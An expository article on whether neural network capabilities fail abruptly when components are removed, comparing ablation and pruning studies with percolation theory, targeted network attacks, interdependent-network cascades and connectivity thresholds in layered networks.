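# Do neural network capabilities fail abruptly when components are removed?

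## What does it mean for a capability to fail abruptly?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. A training procedure adjusts thousands, and nowadays billions, of internal numbers until the outputs are mostly right. Because many parts contribute to each output, researchers can remove some of them from a trained network and measure how much ability remains. Sometimes the ability fades a little with each removal, and sometimes it barely changes over many removals before the output suddenly turns to nonsense. Researchers have long asked which to expect, and the question is hard to answer partly because people use "abrupt" to mean at least three different things.

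### What a network computes

NETtalk, the program that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, is small enough to show all the basic parts. It converts English spelling into speech sounds. An input layer of 203 units encodes a window of seven letters, a middle or "hidden" layer of 80 units transforms that information, and 26 output units encode the sound of the central letter. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It then squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

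output = 1 / (1 + e^(−E)), where E = the sum of (weight × incoming signal)

Whatever NETtalk has learned about pronunciation lies in its 18,629 weights.

Today's language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text and updates that list layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The attention module contains several attention heads, which work side by side and carry information from one position in the text to another. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a block of neurons much like NETtalk's, and it processes each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what one layer does. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it comes to this:

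new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The "old list" term is the residual connection, a path that carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Because of this path, deleting a transformer layer removes only two terms from a long sum, and everything that earlier layers contributed still gets through. NETtalk has no such path, so deleting its hidden layer leaves no route from letters to sounds. In what follows, a component is any removable part: a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a layer.

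### Capabilities and scores

In practice, researchers measure a capability by a score on a task. Barez and colleagues describe a line of research that defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and most removal experiments do the same, explicitly or implicitly. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Its floor is the chance level, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 10% when the task is to recognise one of ten digits and 0.1% when there are a thousand kinds of image. Experiments treat a capability as gone when its score reaches chance.

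The other common score is loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. A correct answer with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. An even spread of probability over ten options gives a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of exactly 10. Loss is the finer instrument. As Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) point out in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, accuracy gives the same credit to an answer held with 99% confidence as to one held with 51%. Loss also has no upper limit, since a network that is confidently wrong does worse than one that guesses. (Whether the choice of score can itself create a cliff is a question for later.)

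### Five ways to interfere with a trained network

Ablation means switching off a component of a trained network to see what changes. Researchers remove the component's signal, usually by replacing it with zero or an average value, and can switch the component back on afterwards.

Pruning permanently removes components, usually to make a model smaller. The simplest methods delete the weights closest to zero, while "structured" methods delete whole neurons or layers.

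Fine-tuning after pruning means training the remaining weights further. This repairs some of the damage, so a score measured afterwards reflects both what the remaining parts could still do right after pruning and what they can relearn.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen skill or piece of knowledge but keeps the rest. Unlearning targets a behaviour, and may do so without removing any neurons.

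Weight corruption changes the values of weights through hardware faults, noise or deliberate attack. All the weights remain, but some of the information they held is lost.

### The removal curve

A removal curve plots performance against the fraction or number of components removed. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) measured several of these curves by setting randomly chosen neurons in the attention modules of four models to zero, in steps of 10%, and recording accuracy and loss. The table gives three points each for Mistral 7B, a language model that predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word), and ViT, an image classifier with a thousand classes.

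| Attention neurons removed | Mistral 7B accuracy | Mistral 7B loss | ViT accuracy | ViT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.05% | 1.89 | 80.32% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 48.03% | 2.49 | 48.65% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 9.53% | 6.75 | 0.50% | 6.99 |

Mistral's perplexity, calculated from these losses, rises from about 7 to 12 and then to 850. Its accuracy drops by 2.4 points for each tenth of the neurons removed over the first half of the damage, and by 9.6 points per tenth after that. ViT's curve also bends, and its loss ends close to the chance level of 6.91, which is the loss from an even guess over a thousand classes. Three measurements per model are too few to show whether either curve has a corner.

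The method of removal also affects the curve. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the signals of half the neurons in Mistral with signals taken from random text, its accuracy was between 18% and 27%, compared with 48% when they used zeros. A single curve therefore can't establish how robust a network is in general. The order of removal matters at least as much. Components can be removed at random, regardless of importance, or in a targeted order that starts with those ranked most important.

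### Three meanings of "abrupt"

In the weakest sense, a capability fails abruptly if performance falls steeply as components are removed. Suppose a network scores 90% on a ten-way test and loses 8 points for each 1% of its neurons removed. Its score would fall to chance once a tenth of its neurons were gone. The network is fragile, but its score declines at a constant rate, so the drop after removing the first 1% would already show how fragile it is.

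A second claim is that the curve has a threshold, where a flat part ends and a falling part begins. Suppose accuracy stays at 90% until 60% of the neurons have been removed, then falls by 4 points for each further 1%, reaching chance at 80% removed. This decline is half as steep as the one before, but it is much harder to anticipate, because tests at 20%, 40% and 55% would all have shown no loss. The point where the decline starts, at 60%, is different from the point where the capability disappears, at 80%. Physicists use the term "critical threshold" for the second.

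The strongest claim is that the capability fails discontinuously, meaning that its score drops from a substantial value to near chance with nothing in between. A single network can't establish this. Neurons can only be removed whole, so every real removal curve falls in steps, and one large step may be an accident of that network. Testing the claim requires comparing networks of increasing size. For example, accuracy might fall from 80% to 10% as removal goes from 55% to 65% in a network of a thousand neurons, from 59% to 61% in one of a hundred thousand, and from 59.9% to 60.1% in one of ten million. This is a discontinuity because the drop keeps its height while its width shrinks towards zero. If the width stayed at ten percentage points in all three networks, the curve would be steep but not discontinuous.

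Much of this vocabulary comes from the physics of phase transitions, particularly percolation theory, which describes how ordinary networks lose their connectedness as nodes or links disappear. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) also mentions percolation transitions in living neural networks whose neurotransmitter receptors had been chemically blocked. Phase transitions are not always abrupt, so the term in a paper's title does not imply a sudden failure. The measured quantity jumps only if the transition is discontinuous, and otherwise falls gradually to zero at the critical threshold.

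Unusually, Pan and colleagues looked for signs of a transition by comparing results across sizes, though the size they varied was the training set's. They trained small networks on between 10,000 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, then switched off random neurons during testing. When 10% of neurons had been switched off at random during training, the loss curves for the different training sets all crossed at the point where about 60% were off during testing. More training data meant lower loss below that point and higher loss above it. They interpret this as a continuous transition, and they saw the same overall pattern in networks of several widths and depths. This is decent evidence that the networks' behavior changes qualitatively near 60%, but it doesn't show whether larger networks fail more abruptly than smaller ones.

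Whether a capability fails abruptly is a separate question from whether its breaking point can be predicted. An experimenter can measure the threshold in one network to within a neuron and still not know the threshold in another.

### Graceful degradation and the newer cliffs

In the 1980s the expectation was firmly on the side of gradual decline. The researchers known as connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, took their cue from brain damage. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, observed that performance deteriorates bit by bit as more neural units die and that "there is no single critical point where performance breaks down". They called this graceful degradation and held it to be natural to their models as well. The contrast they had in mind was the ordinary computer program, in which one broken instruction can wreck the whole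 run. The reason lay in how such networks store things. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, explain that knowledge sits in the strengths of connections, and that a network can spread each item over a great many of them. (They also use "graceful degradation" for something else, the ability to retrieve a memory from a partly wrong cue.)

Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk by adding a random amount to every weight, then measured how many sounds it still produced correctly. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, even though the average weight was only 0.8 in size. Larger changes reduced accuracy gradually. They concluded that "no single link or processing unit is essential". They also found that a damaged network relearned much faster than it had learned originally.

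That result still shows a threshold in the second sense above, though a gentle one, because removal has little effect up to a point and performance declines afterwards. Graceful degradation rules out a sudden drop, but performance can still stay flat at first and give no warning of the decline. Rumelhart and McClelland made a stronger claim about the brain, that the loss in performance is roughly as large as the damage. Mistral 7B does not behave like that. It lost a fifth of its accuracy when half its attention neurons were removed, and more than four fifths when 90% were removed.

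Recent work still includes the older expectation that networks degrade gradually. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as a gradual decrease "without abrupt collapse" and presents a theorem that networks have this property if random neurons were switched off during their training. Its experiments use a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, which is much smaller than a language model.

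Recent reports on large models describe abrupt failure instead. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of language models by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then silenced them in order, starting with the most reactive. In one model with 70 billion weights, they tracked the probability of "Paris" as the answer to a question about the capital of France. It was 0.74 with one neuron silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Qin and colleagues call this a sharp phase transition. Their search stops once perplexity has risen at least tenfold, which guarantees some deterioration by the last step, but does not require the probability of the right answer to fall more than ten-thousandfold, as it did here. The drop is certainly steep, but with only three points on the curve it is hard to tell whether it is a discontinuity in the strict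 sense.

A capability can also decline gradually and then fail suddenly. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tracks two models that describe images. In one of them, InstructBLIP, a score for how well the description fits the picture fell from 30 to 20 over the first 1,100 steps of neuron removal, while the language stayed fairly fluent. By step 1,200 the model had collapsed completely. It was measured only every hundred steps, so the final collapse may have taken anywhere from one step to a hundred.

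These findings conflict less than they seem to. The NETtalk experiment made random changes to every weight at once, while Qin and colleagues searched for the neurons whose loss would do the most harm. A network may well tolerate the first kind of damage and fail under the second.

### Who needs to know

Engineers prune models because smaller ones need less memory, run faster and cost less to deploy. If quality declines gradually as a model shrinks, they can choose how much of it to give up. But if quality holds steady and then collapses, a pruned model with excellent scores may be close to collapse, and engineers couldn't tell from the scores. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) reports a sharp transition to collapsed performance even when fine-tuning follows each round of pruning.

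If a capability declines gradually, a half-finished attempt to delete dangerous knowledge from a model leaves the capability partly working. With a sudden failure, a model that fails the test may need only a small repair to pass it again. NETtalk relearned quickly after damage, an early hint that damaged weights can retain much of the knowledge that a test score no longer reflects. Unlearning by further training also puts the model's other knowledge at risk because it changes shared weights. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* recounts how researchers came to blame shared weights, which also let networks degrade gracefully, for the loss of old knowledge when networks learn something new.

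Whether capabilities fail abruptly also matters for protecting a model's weights against tampering. If capabilities degrade gracefully, an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of the network to disable it, which is difficult to do unnoticed. If corrupting three neurons out of more than a billion is enough, as Qin and colleagues found for a model with 72 billion weights, the attacker needs to alter only a handful of numbers. A list of the critical neurons would then be as useful to the attacker as to the defender.

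## How do networks fall apart when nodes are removed?

Percolation theory models a network as nodes, which can stand for Internet routers, power stations or people, and links, each of which joins two nodes. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Researchers delete nodes and track the size of the largest cluster whose members can still reach one another. The model is so simple that a short calculation often gives the point at which the network will break apart, before any nodes are deleted. But because the model leaves out what travels along the links, a network that is still connected may not work.

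### The condition for a giant component

In a very large network, either every cluster is tiny compared with the whole, or one cluster, called the giant component, holds a fixed share of all nodes however large the network is. When network scientists say that a network has collapsed, they usually mean that it no longer has a giant component. Many nodes may remain, but only in small clusters.

In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), Cohen, Erez and colleagues worked out when a network falls apart, assuming its links run at random between nodes with given numbers of links. If you follow a link to a node that has no others, you have reached a dead end. For a large connected cluster to survive, the nodes reached by following a link must have at least two links on average, one to arrive by and one to leave by.

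The average needs some care, because a node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one. Following links therefore leads to well-connected nodes more often than picking nodes at random does. Weighting each node by its degree gives the average degree of a node reached along a link:

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

Here k is the degree and the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. A giant component exists when κ is greater than 2, a criterion that the mathematicians Molloy and Reed had found by another method in 1995. The argument ignores closed loops of links, which is reasonable near the threshold because loops make up a negligible share of a large network there.

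Now delete a randomly chosen fraction f of the nodes. Each link of a surviving node still leads somewhere with probability 1 − f. In the intact network, a node reached along a link has κ₀ links on average, so κ₀ − 1 of them lead onward, and after the damage (κ₀ − 1)(1 − f) remain. The giant component disappears when that number falls to one:

(κ₀ − 1)(1 − f_c) = 1, and so f_c = 1 − 1/(κ₀ − 1)

Cohen and colleagues reached this equation by recalculating both averages. After removal, ⟨k⟩ becomes (1 − f)⟨k₀⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ becomes (1 − f)²⟨k₀²⟩ + f(1 − f)⟨k₀⟩, where the subscript marks the intact network. Setting ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ to 2 gives the same f_c, which can therefore be predicted from ⟨k₀⟩ and ⟨k₀²⟩ alone.

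### A random graph, worked through

The simplest test case is the random graph of Erdős and Rényi, in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link. Its degrees follow a Poisson distribution, for which ⟨k²⟩ = ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩, so κ₀ = ⟨k⟩ + 1 and the threshold is 1 − 1/⟨k⟩. With an average of four links per node, the network loses its giant component when 75% of its nodes have been removed.

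The size of the giant component before that point follows from a similar argument. Call S the share of surviving nodes that belong to it. A node lies outside only if none of its links leads in, which in a random graph of mean degree 4 has probability exp(−4(1 − f)S). Therefore:

S = 1 − exp(−4(1 − f)S)

The equation has no tidy solution, but trying values of S until both sides agree gives the following.

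| Nodes removed | Links per surviving node | Giant component as share of surviving nodes | Giant component as share of original nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 3.00 | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 1.60 | 64% | 26% |
| 70% | 1.20 | 31% | 9% |
| 74% | 1.04 | 8% | 2% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The giant component's share of the surviving nodes, in the third column, falls steeply near the threshold but does not jump. Deleting the first 1% of nodes lowers the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while deleting the last 1% before the threshold lowers it by nearly 8 points. With 74.9% of the nodes gone, a giant component still exists and holds a little under 1% of the survivors. Near the threshold its share is roughly 8(f_c − f), so it falls to zero in a steep straight line. The fourth column, which gives the component's share of the original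 nodes, never falls by more than 2 points for each 1% removed. Part of the steepness in the third column comes from dividing by a shrinking number of survivors.

Near the threshold, the size of the giant component is proportional to (f_c − f)^β, so β = 1 means it falls to zero in a straight line. *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (Boccaletti, Almendral and colleagues, 2016) calls it a classic result that percolation is continuous "in the vast majority of cases". So when a paper on ordinary networks reports that a network "falls apart" at a critical fraction, it normally means that the giant component shrinks continuously to zero there, perhaps steeply.

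### Why hubs protect a network and also expose it

κ₀ contains the square of the degree, so an uneven spread of links raises it. If every node in a network has exactly four links, κ₀ is 4 and the threshold under random removal is 67%. The random graph with the same average has a modest spread of links and a threshold of 75%. If 90% of nodes have two links and 10% are hubs with 22, the average is still four, but κ₀ is 13 and the threshold is 92%. Random removal mostly removes nodes with two links because they are the majority, and any hub that survives still connects many other nodes.

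In scale-free networks, the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k^(−α), slowly enough that a few nodes have enormous numbers of links. If α is 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, because larger networks contain larger hubs. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the largest degree in a network of N nodes is about N^(1/(α−1)). They used α = 2.5 for the Internet. With that exponent, a network of a million nodes would have a hub with about 10,000 links, κ₀ would be about 100, and the threshold would be about 99%. The threshold approaches 100% as N grows, so an infinite network with α of 3 or less keeps a giant component however large a fraction of its nodes is removed at random, short of all of them. If α is above 3, the threshold stays below 100% even in an infinite network. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, it was near 50% for α = 3.5.

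Targeted removal undoes the protection. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, published the theory a year later. Their argument splits the removal of hubs into two effects that the earlier formula can already handle:

1. The largest remaining degree drops. If the minimum degree is 1, deleting the best-connected fraction f leaves no node with more than about f^(1/(1−α)) links.
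2. The other nodes lose every link that led to a deleted hub. Since the links run at random, this amounts to a random loss of links, and the lost share is f^((2−α)/(1−α)).

For an exponent of 2.5, deleting the most connected 1% of nodes lowers the largest degree to about 22 and removes 22% of the remaining nodes' links. The attacked network behaves like one with much smaller hubs and random damage. Putting both effects into the threshold condition gives (f^(−1/3) − 1)(1 − f^(1/3)) = 1, where f is the fraction of nodes deleted. The solution is f = 5.6%, at which point no remaining node has more than about seven links.

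This calculation treats degrees as continuous numbers. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues solved the problem for whole-number degrees and for any rule that makes a node's chance of removal depend on its degree. Under their condition, the threshold for exponent 2.5 is closer to 2%, because a strict power law contains more nodes with a single link. Both calculations give a threshold of a few per cent, compared with about 99% under random removal.

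| Network | Threshold, random removal | Threshold, best-connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 links per node | 67% | 67% |
| Random graph, mean degree 4 | 75% | 36% |
| 90% of nodes with 2 links, 10% with 22 | 92% | 9.5% |
| Scale-free, exponent 2.5, a million nodes | about 99% | 2% to 6% |

The figures in the table follow from the two formulas, with each node ranked once by its original degree. Networks that depend more on hubs survive more random node removal but less targeted removal.

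Callaway and colleagues also settled a small dispute over whether such networks are fragile. For an exponent of 2.7, a network seems fragile because deleting the 1% of nodes with the most links destroys the giant component. But that deletion removes every node with more than ten links, so the network also seems sturdy, because it holds together until no node has more than ten. The two descriptions fit the same data, plotted against the fraction of nodes deleted in one case and the highest remaining number of links per node in the other.

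When hubs are removed first, a network reaches the threshold after far fewer removals, but the giant component still shrinks to zero without a jump. After such an attack the largest degree is finite, as are all the averages in the calculation, and Cohen and colleagues found β = 1, as in the random graph. Random removal from a scale-free network can give a more gradual approach to the threshold. For exponents between 3 and 4 they obtained β = 1/(α − 3), so at 3.5 the giant component shrinks with the square of the distance to the threshold, more and more slowly as it nears zero.

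### The attack experiments of 2000 and a doubtful number

Before this theory existed, Albert, Jeong and Barabási found the contrast by simulation in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They built a random graph and a scale-free network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, and deleted nodes either at random or starting with those that had the most links. They tracked the average shortest path length between two nodes. In the scale-free network, deleting up to 5% of the nodes at random left that length unchanged, while deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it.

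Under attack, their scale-free model broke up when 18% of its nodes had been removed. They also tested two real networks. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up at about 3%, and a sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages broke up at 6.7%. They based their claim that the web "abruptly falls apart" on the average size of the pieces that broke off, which rose sharply at 6.7%, peaked at about 60 pages and then fell quickly. A peak in fragment size is a good way to locate a threshold, but continuous transitions produce one too, so it doesn't show that the giant component's size changed abruptly.

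Albert and colleagues also gave a threshold of about 0.28 for the random graph and wrote that random and targeted removal affect it in much the same way. But 0.28 can't be right for random removal. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, gives the threshold for random graphs as 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. The graph had a mean degree of 4, so its threshold is 0.75, and with 28% of nodes removed the giant component should still hold more than 90% of the remaining nodes. The review also describes the critical fraction as much lower under attack than under random removal. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the original article the following January, but the case against 0.28 depends only on the formula.

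The 0.28 figure is probably the threshold for a targeted attack on the random graph. The threshold for random failures is almost three times that figure. Ranking the nodes once by their number of links and deleting from the top gives an attack threshold of 36%. According to Callaway and colleagues, Albert's team recounted every node's links after each deletion, which picks better targets and should lower the threshold. The scale-free model shows a similar gap, where the approximation by Cohen's group gives roughly 22% and the simulation gave 18%.

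### How much of the robustness survives in finite networks?

In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues objected that people had too freely applied the famous claim that the Internet could lose 99% of its nodes at random and stay connected. They simulated networks of about a million nodes whose degrees follow a power law from degree 1 upwards. With an exponent of 2.5, the giant component held 60% of the nodes before any damage. After half the nodes had failed, it held only 25% of the survivors, and it vanished when about 90% had failed. With an exponent of 3, they put that threshold at 58%.

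They also pointed out that a much-copied graph from the 2000 paper is easy to misread. It shows the giant component's size divided by the fraction of nodes that remain, so a reader who takes it for the size itself will think the component shrinks far less than it does.

The 90% and 99% thresholds follow from the same theory with different assumptions about the largest hubs. Link's team fixed the number of nodes of each degree in advance, which limits the largest degree to about 223 in a network of a million nodes. Cohen's estimate for the same size allows a hub with 10,000 links. With a largest degree of 223, Cohen's formula also gives 90%. Callaway and colleagues had already used the same theory to find a threshold of 83% for the same exponent when the power law tails off at degrees of around 100.

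The threshold can be hard to know in advance for a scale-free network, because a handful of extreme nodes determine one of the two averages in the formula. Someone who accurately measured the degrees of 99.9% of the nodes but missed the biggest hubs could still get the threshold badly wrong. Even an accurate threshold may be less useful than knowing how many surviving nodes are still connected to the giant component as removal proceeds. If a network keeps a giant component until 90% of its nodes are removed, but three quarters of the surviving nodes are already cut off from it at 50%, most of its users would consider it broken long before the threshold.

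### What produces a real jump

In all the removals so far, deleting a node affects its neighbours only by taking away a link. Jumps appear when one node's failure causes others to fail.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) studies two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computer network that controls it. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, and neither works without the other. A node also stops working if it is cut off from the giant component of its own network. An initial failure in A therefore disables partners in B. Losing those partners cuts more nodes in B off from their giant component, and this disables their partners in A.

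Their equations describe a cascade round by round. Suppose both networks are random graphs with mean degree 4, and 40% of the nodes in A fail at random. Their partners in B fail too, so 60% of each network remains.

In round 1, the remaining nodes in A have 2.4 links each on average. About 88% of them stay connected to one another, and the other 12% are cut off and stop working, along with their partners. That leaves 53% of the original nodes. In round 2, the failures spread to B, which is wired differently. The remaining nodes there have 2.1 links each on average, only 82% of them stay connected, and 43% of the original nodes are left. These losses disconnect more nodes in A, leaving 39% after round 3.

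After that the cascade seems to be stopping. The next rounds leave 36%, 34%, 33%, 31% and 30%, with losses down to about 1.4 points a round. Then the losses grow again, and the following rounds leave 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 18% and 11%. In round 15 the remaining nodes have fewer than one link each, and nothing is left.

If 38% of the nodes fail at the start instead of 40%, the losses die out and 37% of the nodes go on working. The threshold lies in between, at 38.6%. Right at that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and with any more damage none do. A single random graph with the same number of links survives up to 75% removal and then shrinks smoothly to nothing. Put another way, a single random graph needs at least one link per surviving node to keep its giant component, and a coupled pair needs 2.4554. (The paper's abstract has 2.445, which disagrees with its own solution.)

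The reason for the jump shows in the equations. For the single network, the right-hand side of S = 1 − exp(−4(1 − f)S) is close to 4(1 − f)S when S is small. As soon as 4(1 − f) exceeds 1, a tiny giant component can sustain itself, so the giant component can also shrink to an arbitrarily small size before it goes. In the coupled pair, let u be the chance that a surviving node is attached to the working cluster in its own network. A neighbour helps only if it is attached in both networks, which happens with probability u², and the equation becomes:

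u = 1 − exp(−4(1 − f)u²)

For small u, the right-hand side is proportional to u², which is much smaller than u, so a small working cluster can't sustain itself, whatever the value of f. The working cluster is therefore either large or absent, and its size has to jump between the two.

This is a discontinuity in the strict sense. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the range of initial damage over which a network of N nodes could either survive or collapse by chance narrows in proportion to 1/√N. With a hundred times as many nodes, the range is a tenth as wide, but the drop is just as large.

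Hubs don't protect coupled networks from random failure as they do single networks, because when partners are paired at random, a hub in one network may depend on a node with only one or two links in the other. Among coupled networks with the same mean degree, those with a broader spread of degrees fail after fewer random removals, the reverse of what happens in a single network. Coupled scale-free networks with degree exponents between 2 and 3 also have a failure threshold, which a single infinite network of that kind lacks.

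Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, illustrate the mechanism with the blackout that struck Italy on 28 September 2003. They ran their model on a map of the country's power stations and communication servers, with each server drawing power from the nearest station. When one station fails, four servers lose power and three more lose contact with the main communication network. The stations connected to these servers then shut down and disconnect other stations from the grid, and the failures continue until the blackout covers more than half of the system. The simulation uses the real networks but a simple rule for which parts depend on each other, so it shows how such a cascade could run and doesn't reconstruct the actual blackout hour by hour.

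The jump also occurs only if the two networks rely on each other heavily enough. Havlin and colleagues describe a version in which only some nodes need a partner, as when some servers have emergency power. Random graphs still collapse with a jump when 80% of the nodes are dependent, but the transition is continuous again when only 10% are.

### Nodes that need several neighbours, and nodes that overload

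A single network can also fall apart abruptly if its nodes need more than one working neighbour. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) lists this mechanism, known as k-core percolation, among the sources of cascades. A network's k-core is what remains after deleting every node with fewer than k links, then every node this leaves with fewer than k, and so on until no such nodes remain.

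Take k = 3 in the random graph with mean degree 4. The intact graph has a 3-core with 66% of the nodes. Let c be the mean number of links per node that survives random removal, and u the chance that a link leads to a node with at least two further links into the core. For a random graph:

u = 1 − exp(−cu)(1 + cu)

As in the coupled networks, the right-hand side is proportional to u² when u is small, so a tiny core cannot sustain itself. The 3-core exists only if c is at least 3.35, so in this graph it disappears once random removal has taken 16% of the nodes. Just before that, it still contains 27% of the surviving nodes. The giant component contains about 96% of the surviving nodes at that point and lasts until 75% of all nodes have been removed. With k = 2, the equation becomes the one for the giant component, which disappears without a jump. How early the same graph fails under the same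 removals, and whether it fails with a jump, can therefore depend on how many neighbours a node needs.

Overload works differently because one failure can cause others far away in the network. Valdez and colleagues describe a model in which a node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a fixed margin. When a node fails, the paths that used it shift to other routes, which increases the load on other nodes. Nodes that exceed their capacity then fail too. In networks with hubs, a random first failure usually causes no cascade, but losing the node with the most links or the highest load can greatly shrink the working network. In a variant where a fraction of the nodes fail at the start, the collapse is discontinuous if the margin is small and continuous if it is large.

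The course of an overload cascade also depends on the order of failures. In some power-grid models, only one overloaded line fails at a time, and the currents are recalculated before the next failure. These models produce blackouts of all sizes, with small ones the most common. In other models, every overloaded line fails at once, and blackouts tend to be either small or huge. In coupled networks and k-cores, the wiring and the initial damage determine the outcome regardless of order, so their breaking points are easier to predict from a wiring diagram than those of overload cascades.

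Jumps are also dangerous in practice because coupled networks near the threshold can look stable even though a very small amount of extra damage would destroy them. Valdez and colleagues suggest that modest help in the right place might still stop a cascade during its slow middle phase, like the rounds above in which the losses fell to 1.4 points.

### Connectedness as a stand-in for function

Network dismantling is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into pieces below a chosen size. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, note that it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer. A network of only 50 nodes has 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible sets to check. Deleting nodes in order of degree is a rule of thumb, so a threshold measured that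 way is an upper limit on how many nodes must be removed. In the random graph, recounting links after each deletion lowered the threshold from 36% to perhaps 28%, which suggests how much a better method can reduce it.

Artime and colleagues found no general agreement on how to measure the health of a damaged network. Most studies track the largest cluster, or giant component, but some count the network as failed when that cluster is down to 1% of the original size, and others at 10%, 18% or 80%. Artime and colleagues justify measuring connectedness as a "bare-bones requirement" for a system to work, whatever its job. On that view, a system stops working when it loses its giant component, but it can also fail with the component intact.

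A network can become nearly useless while it is still connected. In a healthy random network, the typical distance between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Cohen and colleagues showed that close to the threshold, it grows with the square root of the number of nodes in the giant component. For 10,000 nodes, the square root is 100, while the logarithm to base 4 is less than 7. Messages would still arrive, but over routes many times longer, so a network that has to deliver them quickly would fail before it lost its giant component.

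The threshold formulas also describe an average over all networks with the same degrees, but a real network may have tightly knit groups or other structure that degrees don't capture. Artime and colleagues therefore recommend methods that take the actual list of links as input. Like the formulas, these methods predict only the point at which the network breaks apart, but they often estimate it better.

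Predicting when a network will stop working also requires knowing what its nodes do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *Network Resilience* that the point at which a complex system loses its resilience depends on its wiring and on the equations for how its parts influence one another. In one framework they review, the equations alone set the critical point, while the density, unevenness and symmetry of the wiring affect how close a given system is to it. Percolation theory has no such equations. It can give a threshold for a system's connections, but only an experiment or a model of the system's behaviour can establish whether its function has a threshold in the same place.

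## Does a neural network have a connectivity threshold?

A plain layered network has a connectivity threshold, and a short formula gives its position when neurons are removed at random. A wide network, though, reaches that threshold only when almost all its neurons are gone. Connectivity matters more in pruning, where an algorithm can remove all the weights from one layer while leaving many in the others.

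### Neurons as nodes, weights as links

Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, treat a neural network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each nonzero weight is a link from one layer to the next. They prove that if no path leads from the input layer to the output layer, the network's output is the same for every input. This output can still be nonzero, because neurons usually add a constant (a "bias") to their sums.

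Links can also represent correlated activity instead of weights. *ConwayNet* (2026) records the activity of 1,000 neurons from an image classifier on 1,000 test images, then links pairs of neurons from most to least strongly correlated while tracking the largest cluster. Such a graph describes how a network behaves on a particular set of images. Exact results exist only for the graph of weights, which describes just the network's wiring.

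### The chance that a path survives

Take a network with L hidden layers of W neurons each, in which every neuron has a link to every neuron in the next layer. Remove each hidden neuron with probability p. The chance that a path from input to output survives is:

(1 − p^W)^L

Because each neuron links to every neuron in the next layer, the network has a path from input to output exactly when every layer keeps at least one neuron. If each neuron is removed independently with probability p, a layer of W neurons loses all of them with probability p^W, so it keeps at least one with probability 1 − p^W. The probability that all L layers keep at least one is therefore (1 − p^W)^L. With two layers of three neurons and p = 1/2, this is (7/8)², or about 77%.

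Some language models with about 7 billion weights have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If we treat such a model as a plain stack of fully connected layers, which it isn't, the formula gives the following.

| Neurons removed | Average survivors per layer | Chance of a path |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41 | almost certain (fails about 4 times in 10¹⁷) |
| 99.8% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 4.1 | 59% |
| 99.95% | 2.0 | 1% |

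The chance is one half when 99.906% of the neurons are gone, which leaves fewer than four per layer on average. It falls from nearly one to nearly zero over a range of less than 0.2 percentage points in the share of neurons removed.

Here every remaining neuron stays on a path from input to output as long as each layer has at least one neuron, whereas in the random graphs of the previous section, removals disconnect more and more of the remaining nodes. The connected part of the network therefore shrinks by exactly the number of neurons removed, until a layer loses its last neuron and no path from input to output is left.

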